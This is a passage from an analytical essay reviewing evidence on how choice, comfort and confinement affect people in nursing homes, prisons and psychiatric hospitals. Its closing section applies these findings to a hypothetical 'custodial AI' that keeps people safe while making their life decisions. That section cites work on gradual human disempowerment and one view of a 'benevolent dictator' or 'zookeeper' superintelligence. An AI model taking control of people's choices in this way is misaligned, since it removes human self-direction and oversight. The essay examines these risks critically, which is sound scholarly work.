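On Green's figures, the odds of dying were 2.4 times as high on the second floor, with a rough 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.9 to 6.7. The data are therefore compatible with a large benefit, a small harm or no effect. Hall concludes from the corrected figure that there was no true effect on mortality, and Coyne wrote on Science-Based Medicine that any effect was likely spurious. Both go too far, because a non-significant result doesn't show that the effect is zero.

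Even this range is too narrow, because its calculation assumes that each resident was randomly assigned individually. If three of the deaths on the second floor had happened on the fourth floor instead, the death rates would have been almost equal. One bad outbreak of influenza on the second floor could have produced the difference. The experiment therefore provides very little evidence about whether choice prolongs life.

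Larger surveys do not settle the question either. *Association between sense of control and all-cause mortality* followed a national sample for twelve years and found that people who felt more in control were less likely to die. The researchers adjusted for age and other differences, and describe the link as causal because changes in people's sense of control went with changes in their risk. However, an illness such as heart failure may both reduce a person's control over her life and cause her to die sooner. *Awareness of Age-Related Change as a Behavioral Determinant of Survival Time* found that feeling in control did not predict survival among very old people, who are closer in age to most nursing home residents. Its results also suggested that a fatalistic attitude might protect some of them.

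### Visits that residents could schedule

Richard Schulz (1976) ran an experiment that isolated the effect of choice better than Langer and Rodin's. He randomly assigned 40 residents of an American retirement home to four groups, three of which received visits from college students for about two months. Residents in the first group decided how often the student came and how long each visit lasted. Those in the second had no say but knew in advance when the student would come. Those in the third received unannounced visits. The fourth group had no student visitors.

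Schulz matched the timing of the visits across the groups that had visitors, so visited residents who could not choose got about as much company as those who could. Residents who controlled the visits became more active and did better on measures of health and mood than those with unannounced visitors or none. But residents who knew when to expect the visits and had no control over them did just as well. Schulz concluded that the benefit came from being able to predict the visits.

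This result counts against the idea that choice itself helped. It also helps explain one of Goffman's examples, the patient who cannot count on getting a razor before a visitor arrives. A woman who knows that a student is coming at three on Tuesday can put on a good dress, save up a story and look forward to the visit all morning, even if someone else picked the time.

Each group had only about ten people, though, so the study could easily have missed a moderate extra benefit of choice. It also looked only at pleasant visits. Choosing when to see a friendly student may matter less than being able to refuse a bath or send away someone you dislike, and knowing that something unpleasant is coming might only give you longer to dread it.

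The students stopped visiting when the program ended. Schulz and Barbara Hanusa (1978) checked on the residents 24, 30 and 42 months after the experiment, hoping to find lasting benefits. Staff ratings of health and zest for life had fallen sharply in the two groups that had originally improved and had stayed about the same in the other two.

Missing the company does not seem to explain the decline, because the residents with unannounced visits had lost visitors too and did not decline in the same way. Schulz and Hanusa thought the experiment had raised some residents' expectations of having a say, or at least of knowing what would happen, and that ending it had disappointed them. They suggested that Langer and Rodin's residents did better in the long run because the message had encouraged them to see themselves as competent, a belief they could keep acting on after the researchers left.

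This explanation is plausible, but it comes from comparing two small studies in different homes. By the last visit, some of Schulz's residents had died or moved away, so a few people's illnesses could have changed the averages. Still, the finding is a good reason for nursing homes not to start a scheme like this unless they can keep it going, because residents may be worse off after losing a choice than if they had never had it.

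### What later work in nursing homes adds

Later experiments, most of them small, found similar short-term gains. In *Effects of a Control-Relevant Intervention on Nursing Home Residents' Perceived Competence*, 14 residents heard a message about control and responsibility and also got opportunities to exercise them. Another 14 heard about the home's commitment to caring for them. The residents given more control reported feeling more competent and having higher self-esteem. They had been told to feel much the same way, so some may have been repeating the message.

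Knight, Haslam and Haslam (2010) studied 27 people moving into a new care home in England. As a group, residents on one floor helped choose the decor of their shared rooms, while managers chose it for the other floor. The residents who took part got on better with each other and with staff, reported better well-being, and used the shared rooms more. They may have used the rooms more just because the decor suited their taste, but that is still a benefit. Like Langer and Rodin, the researchers compared one floor with another, so they could not easily rule out other differences between the floors.

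Surveys cover many more residents. *A Quantitative Meta-Analysis and Qualitative Meta-Synthesis of Aged Care Residents' Experiences* (Bradshaw, Anderson and Banday, 2023) combined the results of many studies and found that autonomy correlated at 0.33 with well-being. Feeling controlled correlated at -0.16 with well-being overall, but at -0.28 with psychological well-being and only 0.02 with physical well-being.

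These correlations fit the idea that restriction mostly affects how residents feel, but they do not prove it. Depressed residents may notice the rules more, and their choices less, than cheerful residents living under the same conditions. Staff may also let healthier residents do more for themselves, although we would then expect a clearer link with physical health.

Residents care about small decisions. *Older people's perceived autonomy in residential care* found that they wanted a say over mostly routine matters, including food, sleep, washing, clothes, money, visitors and the decoration of their rooms. Many homes now try to offer more of these choices as part of what they call person-centered care. *Effects of person-centered care on residents and staff in aged-care facilities* found only seven studies good enough to include, of which only one was a randomized trial. One well-known program,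 the Eden Alternative, was associated with less boredom and helplessness. But it also brings animals, plants and children into the home, so residents may be less bored because there is more going on.

### Kiosks in prisons

Prisoners are usually younger and healthier than nursing home residents, and they lose more of their freedom. Jolene van der Kaap-Deeder and colleagues (2017) surveyed about 150 prisoners in Belgium. Those who thought the prison gave them more choice were more likely to feel they acted of their own will, and they reported a better quality of life.

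The survey questioned each prisoner only once, and it measured how much choice he thought he had. Two men on the same wing may have the same jobs and activities open to them, but the one who gets on with the officers knows about more of them. He may also have a better life in prison for other reasons. The study is therefore consistent with choice making prison more bearable, but it could not show what would happen if a prison offered more choice.

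Cynthia McDougall and colleagues (2017) studied 13 prisons in England and Wales that installed self-service kiosks over about seven years. Prisoners could use the kiosks to order meals, book visits and manage their money. Because the prisons installed them at different times, the researchers could compare each prison before and after installation, and also compare it with prisons that did not yet have kiosks. This method, called a stepped-wedge design, helps separate the effect of the kiosks from national changes, such as a new sentencing law, that would affect all the prisons in the same year.

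Disciplinary offenses fell after prisons installed the kiosks. Reoffending in the year after release also fell, by 5.36 percent, compared with 0.78 percent in similar prisons without kiosks. Prisoners said they felt more in control and more confident about using technology outside.

These results cover far more people than the nursing home experiments, and some come from official records rather than the opinions of people who knew about the change. But the researchers did not randomly choose which prisons got the kiosks first. A governor who is keen to install them may also be training officers better or getting drugs off the wings. If he does all this in the same year, some of the benefits of those other changes will look like effects of the kiosks.

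The kiosks also gave prisoners few new choices. Most could already pick a meal or ask for a visit by giving a paper form to an officer, who might lose it or take a week to answer. With a kiosk, prisoners could make the request themselves and see the result. Their earlier reliance on officers is close to the harm Goffman described when he objected to adults having to go through staff for small things. Fewer lost forms would mean fewer arguments, which could explain the fall in disciplinary offenses even if nobody felt more self-reliant.

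The fall in reoffending is more surprising. Booking visits easily may have helped men stay in touch with their families, and using the kiosk may have given them some practice in managing money. But a kiosk is a small influence compared with the housing, jobs and addictions that affect whether a man reoffends. Only a randomized trial would make this part of the result convincing.

### When patients did better with less say

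Some of the best evidence against relying on choice comes from a psychiatric hospital in Illinois. Gordon Paul and Robert Lentz (1977) compared three programs for patients with severe, chronic mental illness, nearly all diagnosed with schizophrenia. They matched three groups of 28 patients, who had spent an average of about seventeen years in hospitals. Nobody had been able to place these patients outside. New patients replaced those who left. The programs ran for more than four years, and the researchers then spent another eighteen months following patients who had left.

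One group lived in a therapeutic community, where staff treated patients as responsible adults and expected them to help decide how the unit ran. The group discussed problems in meetings, and staff and other patients put social pressure on anyone who behaved badly. Paul and Lentz called this milieu therapy.

Another group lived under a token economy, in which staff paid patients in tokens for specified behavior. A patient could earn a token in the morning by passing an eleven-point inspection of his appearance, and more by making his bed, behaving well at meals or joining a class. He needed tokens to buy meals and small luxuries. Staff broke difficult skills into steps and rewarded patients for each step. The remaining group got ordinary hospital care, mainly drugs and supervision.

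| | Token economy | Milieu therapy | Ordinary hospital care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waking hours filled with planned activity | 85% | 85% | 5% |
| Left and stayed out for at least 90 days | 97.5% | 71% | 45% |
| Reached independent living | 11% | 7% | 0% |
| Taking antipsychotic drugs near the end | 11% | 18% | 100% |

The token economy did best, even though its staff decided in great detail how patients should behave. Idleness cannot explain the difference, as it might in many comparisons of wards, because patients in both new programs were equally busy. Kinder or more enthusiastic nurses are not a good explanation either, because the same staff worked in both units. If these patients had mainly needed a share in decisions, the milieu program should have done best.

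It did do better than ordinary care, but this is weak evidence that choice helps, because its patients also had far more to do, more attention from staff and fewer drugs.

The token economy mostly rewarded competence. Many of the patients had trouble washing, speaking clearly or sitting through a meal, and these problems kept them in the hospital. The program taught them these skills, and the tokens gave them a reason to practice. Patients might have needed to regain some skills before they could make much use of the choices on offer. For example, a patient who can vote on the laundry schedule at a ward meeting may not be able to follow the discussion.

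Still, the token economy gave patients two of the kinds of personal control that Goodstein and her colleagues distinguished. A patient on the token ward had little choice over the rules, but he could predict exactly what would earn a token, and his own actions decided whether he got it. He could then choose what to buy. A patient in the milieu unit had more say over the rules, but speaking at a meeting might change nothing that he noticed. Paul and Lentz's trial may therefore show that a clear link between effort and reward helped these patients more than a share in running the ward.

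The two programs were also much closer in how many patients went on to live independently. The percentages in the table amount to three of 28 patients from the token economy and two of 28 from the milieu unit. Most of the others who left went to sheltered homes, where other people ran much of their lives. The token economy was clearly better at getting patients out of the hospital, but there is little sign that it helped more of them run their own lives.

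Earlier research suggests that some patients could do more than they usually did. At another Illinois hospital, Teodoro Ayllon and Nathan Azrin (1965) paid 44 patients in tokens for jobs on the ward, and together the patients worked about 45 hours a day. When staff gave them the same tokens whether or not they worked, the total dropped to about one hour, then rose again when they had to earn the tokens. The patients could still work, but like most people outside hospitals, most of them would do it only if they were paid for it.

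A token economy also resembles the privilege system that Goffman criticized, in which inmates earned back ordinary comforts by obeying. Defenders of tokens can reply that publishing a list of what tokens buy is fairer than letting attendants hand out favors to patients they like. But a token economy gives staff great power over people who cannot leave. In 1972 a federal court in Alabama ruled in *Wyatt v. Stickney* that committed patients had a right to basics such as proper meals, a comfortable bed and some privacy. Programs there could no longer use these as rewards and had to offer extras instead.

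### Tenants who chose their own flats

Housing first programs give people back much more control than any of these experiments did. Gulcur and others reported on a New York trial of homeless people with serious mental illness, in which housing first tenants could also choose which services to use.

Ronni Greenwood and colleagues (2005) used interviews with 197 of the participants over three years to examine whether choice affected their symptoms. People in the housing first program felt they had more choice, and those who felt they had more choice had fewer psychiatric symptoms. Mastery, the feeling of control over what happens in one's life, seemed to explain much of this link.

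Random assignment makes the first finding convincing, because the two groups should have been alike at the start. It doesn't do the same for the link between choice and symptoms, because people weren't randomly assigned to feel that they had choices. Someone whose symptoms have eased may see more options and feel more capable, whatever program they are in.

When Sam Tsemberis, Leyla Gulcur and Maria Nakae (2004) directly compared the housing first group with the other group after two years, they found no significant difference in symptoms. If housing first gave people more choice, and choice reduced symptoms by much, the housing first group should have had fewer. At Home/Chez Soi, a Canadian trial with more than 2,000 participants, also found that symptoms improved about equally in both groups, although housing first kept far more people in stable homes. The symptoms of psychosis may not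 depend much on choice, or the benefit may be too small to detect among everything else that happens to people who have been homeless.

People in the New York program still valued the choice, and it helped them stay housed. A person may reasonably prefer to choose where they live even if doing so doesn't improve their symptoms.

### An apartment instead of a ward

A recent trial in China appears to provide the missing experiment, in which patients with schizophrenia all get the same treatment but some live somewhere freer. In *The efficacy of homestyle rehabilitation on negative symptoms in chronic schizophrenia*, Chai, Liu and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned half of 100 inpatients in Beijing to stay on the ward and half to move into apartments, each shared by four to six patients and a trained caregiver. Both groups had the same training on medication, their illness, self-care and social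 skills three times a week for three months.

Negative symptoms lessened in both groups, but more in the apartments. On one scale, they fell by 2.55 points in the apartments and 1.25 on the ward. The difference was smaller on the main scale, where they fell by 3.12 points in the apartments and 2.42 on the ward. Delusions and hallucinations hardly changed in either group. These results look more hopeful than those from Friern, where patients who had left had the same symptoms after a year as those who stayed.

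However, the trial does not isolate choice, because patients in the apartments had fewer people around them, a caregiver of their own and more contact with the neighborhood. The researchers credit the friendlier surroundings, less shame about being a patient and better self-esteem, but they did not measure shame, self-esteem or how much patients decided for themselves. Patients in the apartments may not have had more choice, since a caregiver could still set every mealtime.

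Depression changed the most. The average score fell from 3.24 to 1.37 in the apartments, but only from 3.56 to 3.35 on the ward. People whose depression improved also tended to have fewer negative symptoms afterward. Depressed people are often quiet and inactive, so the apartments may have relieved patients' depression without changing the withdrawal caused by their schizophrenia. The psychiatrists who rated the patients may also have known where each one lived, which could have biased the ratings. Even a small bias matters here because the difference on the main scale was less than one point.

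Weber, Monero Flores and colleagues (2022), in *Patients' Health & Well-Being in Inpatient Mental Health-Care Facilities*, searched for studies of how features of psychiatric buildings, including freedom of choice, affect the people in them. They found 26 studies, but only "indicative" evidence of any effect on patients' health and well-being. A better experiment would take similar wards and randomly choose which ones let patients decide when to eat, wash and go out, with the same staff and activities on every ward. It would need to run for years, because long-stay patients in London took more than a year to show much change.

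### What the choices left out

Routine choice probably makes residents somewhat happier and more active. The individual experiments are weak, but they mostly agree, and residents ask for more choice. The benefits may disappear or even reverse when residents lose the choice. It is much less clear that routine choice reduces the symptoms of schizophrenia, improves physical health or prolongs life. Some of the apparent benefit of choice may come from knowing what will happen, as in Schulz's experiment, or from getting a reliable response to one's efforts, as on the token ward.

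People did not regain full control of their lives in any of these studies. A resident in Connecticut could choose which night to watch a film, but the researchers did not offer her the means to go home. A prisoner with a kiosk could book a visit but could not leave the prison. Even the New York tenants had to meet staff regularly and accept help managing their money, and they could choose only among flats the program could afford.

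An experiment on self-direction would be hard to run. Researchers can't randomly release prisoners, and a frail woman who needs help getting out of bed may have nowhere else to go, even if they give her the right to leave. These limits partly explain the lack of evidence that self-direction improves people's lives. The modest effect of letting residents choose film nights doesn't show that losing self-direction does little harm.

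## Do comfortable institutions still harm the people in them?

The choice experiments gave residents a little more control over lives that otherwise stayed much the same. Some Norwegian prisons have done nearly the reverse, providing good rooms, civil officers and worthwhile work to men who still cannot leave. If prisoners do well there, much of the harm in other prisons probably comes from squalor, danger and ill-treatment. Any harm that persists is more likely to come from confinement or from having other people decide how one lives.

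### Halden and Bastøy

Prisoners have very different amounts of control in Norway's two most famous prisons, though reporters tend to treat the two as alike. At Halden, which opened in 2010, each man has a cell with its own bathroom, refrigerator and television, and officers sit and eat with the prisoners. *Time* called it the world's most humane prison. Shammas (2015) points out in *A prison without walls* that Halden is also a high-security prison, with a concrete wall as imposing as any in the world, and that the men still spend much of the day locked up.

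Bastøy is an open prison on an island in the Oslo fjord, with room for about 115 men. Shammas, a sociologist, spent three months in 2011 at a place he calls "Prison Island", and his description fits Bastøy. Prisoners arrive by ferry. About half of the new prisoners live in two dormitory buildings and the rest in small wooden houses, where four to six men divide the cooking and cleaning among themselves. They walk or cycle to the fields, the stables or the school. Most could escape easily, and one man left in a stolen canoe. Many Norwegian prisoners also get eighteen days of home leave a year, or thirty if they have children to look after.

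Halden combines comfort with close control, while Bastøy has plainer rooms but gives prisoners many everyday choices. Both prisons limit how far prisoners can direct their own lives. A man on Bastøy can decide to go for a run after supper or study for a diploma, which may change his later life, but officials still decide when he goes home and whether he stays on the island.

Most of the men on the island had already served at least half of their sentences in closed prisons. They called the harm those prisons had done to them *soningsskade*, or "sentencing injury". Shammas lists a weakened will, social awkwardness, and a dread of crowds and traffic. The Norwegian authorities readily admit that open prisons exist partly to repair this damage. Norway's closed prisons are comfortable by most countries' standards, so if they cause these injuries, comfort does not prevent them. But Shammas did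 not measure the injuries, and some of the men may have been awkward in crowds before they went to prison.

### The pains of freedom

Some of the men found the island's freedom painful. Shammas interviewed fifteen of them, and *The pains of freedom* (2014) sorts their complaints into five kinds: confusion, anxiety and boundlessness, ambiguity, relative deprivation, and individual responsibility. Unlike the deprivations Sykes described, these pains came partly from the freedom the prison gave the men.

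Relative deprivation means feeling badly off in comparison with something close at hand. The prisoners could see the lit windows of ordinary houses across the water, and some found this view of normal life bittersweet. A man in a windowless cell has a worse life, but he doesn't have this evening reminder of the life he is missing.

The men who complained about responsibility were mostly worried about losing their place on the island. Officers counted them three times a day, enforced a curfew from eleven at night and could demand a urine sample at any time. Three strikes on a man's record usually meant a transfer to a closed prison, which the men called "getting sent". In 2011 officers sent back 29 prisoners, about a fifth of those who passed through the island that year.

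A prisoner whom Shammas calls Mario was expecting to meet a friend one day when he learned that the friend was gone. The friend had put a sock over a smoke detector so that he could smoke in his room. Mario did the same with a plastic bag, though he took it down each night. He was about to move to a halfway house and start a job outside, and he thought that if he were transferred he would lose both, and perhaps his wife as well. Prisoners had little means of appealing against a transfer.

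Shammas argues that an open prison controls men by giving them something to lose and threatening to take it away. Officers in a maximum-security prison can't use such threats as precisely, because their prisoners have almost nothing left to lose. Goffman described a similar privilege system in hospitals, where the rewards were cigarettes and better wards, whereas in the open prison they were a job and a marriage.

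The men's fear of a transfer is also good evidence that they preferred the island, since the threat would not have worked if they had found its freedom worse than a locked cell. Their anxiety came less from comfort or freedom than from knowing that a mistake could send them to a closed prison. A system with nowhere worse to send people would presumably cause less anxiety.

Some prisoners did not want all the freedom on offer. Joseph liked the dormitory, where he cleaned when it was his turn and otherwise had nothing to do with anybody. The prison expected men to move on to the shared houses, and he could not choose whether to go. He would have more say in how his household ran there, but he dreaded having to wait for the bathroom and live closely with people who might get him into trouble. Another man already had housemates who smoked indoors and broke the curfew, and he feared that officers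 would punish the whole house without asking who was to blame.

Others liked the life. One man looked after the horses used for the garbage rounds. He said the rounds did not interest him much, but he cared that the animals had food and water and that people treated them properly.

### Norway compared with England and Wales

Fifteen interviews on one island cannot show how most prisoners feel. For *Nordic Penal Exceptionalism*, Crewe, Ievins and colleagues (2022) surveyed prisoners in 13 prisons in Norway and in England and Wales. *Contrasts in freedom*, which uses the survey to compare open and closed prisons, reports that 1,082 people took part. The results were consistently better in Norway, but prisoners there still reported considerable pain and frustration.

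Crewe and colleagues think Norway did better mainly because its open prisons are much better and it uses them much more. About a third of its prison places are in open prisons. If good cells and polite officers were enough, Norway's closed prisons should have accounted for most of its lead. This suggests that being able to walk to work and run a household matters more to prisoners than a pleasant cell.

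However, open prisons differ from closed ones in more than freedom. The same research project found that in both countries, prisoners felt safer in open prisons, and safety alone could make people much happier. Officials also choose men they expect to behave for open prisons, and send back those who do not. A man who could not cope on the island would have filled in his questionnaire in a closed prison, making the open prison look better and the closed one worse.

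The two countries' prisoners also face different futures. Shammas puts the average Norwegian sentence at about two months, and people leaving prison there return to a generous welfare state. Someone with six weeks left will probably find the same room easier to bear than someone with fifteen years left. Crewe and colleagues say that comparisons like theirs are always imperfect.

The good conditions may not last, either. *‘Exceptional’ Open Prisons Under Pressure* draws on interviews with 51 prisoners at Bastøy and Leira, another open prison, during a period of budget cuts and COVID-19 restrictions. Both prisons had fewer activities and more restrictions than before. At Bastøy, prisoners also saw less of the staff and trusted them less. Unlike hotel guests, prisoners can't leave when conditions get worse, so even a man who is content in a good prison depends on other people continuing to pay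 for it and run it well.

### Tightness

Comfort and courtesy can also come with closer supervision of what a prisoner thinks. The criminologist Ben Crewe called this "tightness" in 2011, based on his research in an English medium-security prison. He distinguished it from depth, which is how far a prisoner feels from freedom, and weight, which is how heavily the prison bears down on him. A prison may be very tight even if kind officers and decent food keep its weight low.

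*The contemporary pains of imprisonment* (2019), a study of six men at the therapeutic prison Grendon, lists three pains that Crewe thought modern prisons had added to those Sykes described: uncertainty, psychological assessment and self-government. The three are connected. Officers and psychologists write reports on a prisoner's attitude, relationships and insight into his crime. These reports affect his privileges, his move to an easier prison and, if his sentence has no fixed end, his release. He seldom knows which remark will end up in a report or how the reader will take it, so he watches everything he says. Eventually staff hardly need to give him orders, because he works out what they would want and does it.

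Prisoners had reasons to welcome this system. Officers were less likely to hit or humiliate them than in the past, and a man who wanted to get on could earn better conditions. Others disliked it because they could not tell where they stood. Some who had known older and rougher prisons missed them, because harsh officers gave orders but did not interfere with what prisoners thought. It is also harder for a prisoner to know how to resist a friendly woman who gives him a questionnaire and can delay his release by a year than to hate a bully. One of the English prisoners compared his life to walking on eggshells, and a man at Ila, a high-security prison in Norway, later used the same expression.

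Tightness is unpleasant, but whether it damages people is less clear. Nearly everyone with a job behaves partly to please a boss, and a prisoner who learns to control his temper to earn home leave may keep the habit and be glad of it. The danger to his self-direction is that he stops asking what he himself thinks, because only the assessor's opinion has consequences. Interviews during a sentence cannot easily show whether this has happened, because a man who complains about having to perform has evidently kept some opinions of his own, and one who has lost them may not complain.

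Assessment can continue after release. *'Parole is worse than doing time'* (2026) reports that eight people on parole after *forvaring*, Norway's most severe sentence, which has no fixed end, felt imprisoned despite being free. They are a small and unusual group, but they were living outside prison, so the quality of prison cells cannot explain how they felt.

### Bollate and the Chester unit

Supporters of comfortable prisons often point to low reoffending rates. Shammas cites rates of 20 to 30 percent within two years in Denmark, Norway and Sweden and nearly 40 percent in the United Kingdom, but warns that such figures are very hard to compare. He also says nobody knows whether open prisons rehabilitate people better, because the men officials pick for them would probably have done fairly well anywhere.

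The economists Giovanni Mastrobuoni and Daniele Terlizzese avoided much of this problem in *Leave the Door Open?* (2022), a study of Bollate, a prison near Milan. Cells there stay open during the day, and prisoners have far more work and training than in most Italian prisons. Officials choose many of Bollate's prisoners, but they have also moved others there because nearby prisons were overcrowded. The economists compared men who had served similar sentences but had spent different shares of them at Bollate. They estimated that replacing a year in a closed prison with a year at Bollate lowered reoffending by about 6 percentage points, from around 40 percent.

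This is better evidence than a comparison of countries, provided that overcrowding led to men being transferred more or less at random. It does not show that freedom made the difference, because men at Bollate also had a better chance of learning a trade, and earning a wage may do more to keep them from stealing than having had more freedom in prison.

In 2022, Chester, a state prison near Philadelphia, opened a unit known as Little Scandinavia, with single rooms for 64 men, a shared kitchen where they cook their own food, and many more officers per prisoner than usual. Most residents won their places in a lottery. The men who entered and lost make a fair comparison group, since they should have been much like the winners beforehand.

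Early accounts describe a calm unit with little violence. But with just 64 places, only a large difference could be distinguished from chance. The men also get better rooms, better relations with staff and more choice in their daily routines all at once, so the effects of each are hard to separate. Because they remain in an ordinary American prison with the same sentences as before, the lottery can test whether comfort and small freedoms help people who are still confined, but not how much confinement itself harms them.

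Reoffending also doesn't measure wellbeing. One former prisoner may commit no more crimes because he is too frightened or depressed to leave his room, while another who was happy and capable in prison may steal because he cannot pay the rent. A prison could reduce new crimes, which courts and the public have good reason to care about, and still leave its former prisoners lonely and unable to run their lives.

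### Forensic patients who learn to agree

Forensic patients are assessed even more closely than prisoners, because doctors may count their opinions as symptoms. In Sweden, a court can sentence an offender with a serious mental disorder to forensic care with no fixed end, and another court reviews the case every six months. For *Dual-roles and beyond*, Pedersen, Radovic and colleagues (2025) interviewed 13 such patients, along with psychiatrists and lawyers.

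The patients had learned that agreeing with staff helped. One explained that "if you disagree, then they consider you ill", and that a patient who did as staff said was considered well. Another advised submitting to the doctor, staying calm and accepting another six months if necessary. A third wanted to tell the court what he had told the interviewer, but feared he would never get out if he did. One had concluded that he could get out by trying to stay, because the hospital would eventually throw him out.

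One psychiatrist said he wanted patients to take their medication and be ready to defend taking it, even to a future doctor who suggested stopping. His motive was reasonable, since someone who stops an antipsychotic may relapse and hurt somebody. But it may be hard to tell a patient who has come to understand his illness from one who has learned to give the right answer whatever he thinks.

This can make the assessment less accurate. *Personal recovery and its challenges in forensic mental health* (Senneseth, Pollak and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 21 studies, whose participants were mostly inpatients. One patient would never tell a doctor that noise on the ward was too much for him, because he might lose his leave. Patients used the phrase "feeding the beast" for meeting other people's expectations to earn rewards. If a hospital punishes patients for reporting distress honestly, they will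 report it less often and look better than they are.

Patients in the review also said that having responsibility taken away made life feel meaningless. They were bored, and some slept through the day to pass the time. One said he had "more of an existence" than a life. More than half of what Senneseth and colleagues recorded as obstacles to recovery concerned powerlessness, including pointless rules and not knowing when the stay would end. That share reflects how often the subject came up in the studies, not how many patients felt powerless. Boredom and powerlessness are also hard to separate, as they were on the wards that Wing and Brown studied.

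Some patients valued the restrictions. The ban on alcohol helped a few, and one man thought that without confinement he would be "six feet under by now". Many wanted protection from violent patients and hoped for professional support long after discharge. Good relationships with staff mattered a great deal to their recovery. These patients wanted both safety and a say in their care, and did not seem to think they had to choose between them. They found decisions easier to accept when staff explained the reasons or asked for their opinion first, which takes little effort and does not require loosening the restrictions.

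### Dependence in supported housing

People can become dependent on an institution without being locked in. Supported housing usually gives former patients a decent room, company and staff on call. Chow and Priebe report that residents of highly structured housing can still show a distinct pattern of dependency, and they think well-meant paternalism may reinforce it, since residents have little left to do for themselves when staff manage their symptoms, money and appointments.

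However, people may be called "dependent" either because they cannot do a task or because they have stopped doing it. A man who cannot remember to turn off the stove will need someone to check it whatever staff do. Another man can cook but has stopped because staff serve dinner at six. The two would count as equally dependent in a survey that records how much help each gets. Staff could tell them apart by withdrawing help with one task for a few weeks, with someone nearby for safety.

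Staffed housing does not always make people less capable, since the Friern patients at first gained domestic skills in it. The effect probably depends largely on whether staff cook for the residents or with them. A published debate in Germany over closed psychiatric homes raised a similar issue. Reumschüssel-Wienert argued that some people cannot organize their time or look after themselves without such a home. Crefeld agreed that they need help, but objected that closed homes tend to give all residents the same package of help whether or not they need it.

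Others have argued that permanent care is good for some people. Chow and Priebe cite Wasow, who wrote in 1986 that institutions do not necessarily cause dependency and offer people with chronic illness a stable home and protection from a hostile public. In 1961 Pine and Levinson compared patients who entered a mental hospital voluntarily with college students, for whom living in an institution can be a chance to grow. Unlike patients, though, students know roughly when they will graduate, and employers think better of them afterward.

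### Samuel's decision to stay

Samuel, the Northern Irish patient who refused discharge after 25 years as an involuntary patient, seems to have found the kind of home that Wasow had in mind. One can read his refusal as a sound preference for asylum in the old sense of a refuge. In his last ten years he went to church regularly and worked in other churchgoers' gardens, so he had plenty of chances to see life outside. The hospital gave him a bed, meals and familiar company, and he could come and go. Outside, a single man with little money might have ended up in a rented room where nobody spoke to him. Many people without a mental illness would make the same choice without anyone thinking they needed treatment for it.

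On the other reading, the hospital produced the preference. The philosopher Jon Elster used the term "sour grapes" for the way people stop wanting what they cannot have. Samuel could not have a home of his own for 25 years, and he may have protected himself by ceasing to want one. His happiness does not refute this, because giving up a hopeless wish can make a person happier. Wing's finding that patients who had stayed longer were less willing to leave fits this account, but it also fits others.

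The two readings are more compatible than they look. The hospital could have changed what Samuel wanted or what he could get. While he was inside, he lost the years in which he might have married, learned a trade or bought a house. If this loss of opportunities was the main effect, his decision to stay was sensible given the options he had left, but the hospital had still harmed him by narrowing them. Asking whether he was happy at the end would not reveal that harm.

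Instead of asking him on the ward, it would have been fairer to let him try a flat for a year, while the hospital kept his bed, and then choose between them. Preferences can change after a move, and most of the Cane Hill patients who gave their views preferred their new homes to the hospital. Other long-stay patients in Northern Ireland did leave. *Leaving hospital* (Donnelly, McGilloway and colleagues, 1996) followed 188 who moved out of the region's six main psychiatric hospitals between 1990 and 1992.

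If Samuel had tried the flat and come back, it would be hard to justify overruling him. All preferences have causes, and people do not usually lose the right to choose a home because their upbringing shaped what they like. Forcing him out would also have taken away a choice he had finally been able to make for himself. The offer would have been worth much more to him in his second year in the hospital, when he may still have had friends outside and a job to go back to, than in his twenty-sixth.

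## Which harms would remain under an AI that provides comfort and safety?

Samuel could walk out of the hospital gate, see how other people lived, and go back because he preferred the hospital. Several writers on artificial intelligence (AI) describe a future in which machines do most of the work and make most of the important decisions. People have what they need, and nearly all of them live more comfortably than Samuel did, but they can't choose, as he could, between that life and another.

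### Comfort without a say

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose power without any machine rebelling. Companies and governments now serve people fairly well, partly because they need workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can do the work better and more cheaply, companies that keep humans in charge will lose business to those that don't, and governments will depend less on their citizens.

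Kulveit and colleagues call the milder version relative disempowerment. People stay rich, living on investments or a state income, while crime falls and public services improve. Elections continue, but politicians rely on AI to advise them on what laws to pass and even what the law is. In the harsher version, absolute disempowerment, people struggle to get food, land or energy because AI systems outbid them. Only the milder version leaves people comfortable but without control. Kulveit and colleagues write that a culture full of AI friends, therapists and romantic partners is "not obviously bad in and of itself", but they consider the loss of influence an enormous loss of human potential even if nobody's quality of life falls.

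Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, imagines an AI that acts entirely in people's interests. He compares this to a conservatorship, in which a judge appoints a guardian to manage the money and life choices of someone considered unable to manage them. If an AI chose careers, homes and partners better than people could, people would have to either obey it or decide for themselves and do worse. Krook thinks all of humanity could end up under a conservatorship for its own good.

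Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, worry that an AI that tries to give people what they want will find it easier to simplify those wants than to satisfy them. They illustrate this with a mouse on a grid whose squares contain basic food, better food, company, danger and something unknown. An AI looking after the mouse removes the danger, then other squares too, until the mouse has only what it needs to survive. Mitelut and colleagues call the human equivalent "domestication".

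Other writers find the prospect more attractive. *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (2026) lists "benevolent dictator" and "zookeeper" among the ways a superintelligent AI might treat people. It suggests that such an AI could set up a kind of Garden of Eden where humans live happily, while giving up almost nothing itself.

From here on, "custodial AI" means a system that keeps people safe and comfortable while making the decisions that shape their lives. It is hypothetical, and no institution has reproduced it, since asylums were seldom comfortable and most prisoners in Norway's comfortable prisons go home within months. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, accept that people could permanently lose their influence while remaining prosperous, but caution that many such scenarios depend on capabilities not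 yet demonstrated. Research on institutions can suggest which harms to look for, but not how likely the scenario is.

### The harms one by one

The table rates the evidence for each cause as it operated in hospitals and prisons. In the last column, "would remove" means the harm is incompatible with safety and comfort, "could remove" means the outcome depends on how the AI treats people, and "would keep" means the harm is part of what makes the AI custodial.

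| Harm | Best-supported cause | Strength of the evidence | Under a custodial AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brutality | Staff had power over people who could not leave or complain effectively | Strong that it happened; weaker on how far it caused apathy | Would remove |
| Squalor | Little money, and inmates with no political influence | Moderate, mostly from historical records | Would remove |
| Isolation | Distance from family and friends, and wary neighbors | Moderate | Could remove |
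| Idleness | Too little work and activity | Moderate for some withdrawal in the 1960s; weak in later studies | Could remove |
| Batch treatment | Managing many people with few staff | Weak: Goffman's comparison of cases, which nobody has tested directly | Could remove |
| Petty permission-seeking | Rules that made people go through staff for small things | Moderate that people dislike it; weak that it disables them | Could remove |
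| Lost skills | No occasion to use them | Fairly strong for domestic skills | Could remove for everyday skills; would keep for the decisions the AI makes |
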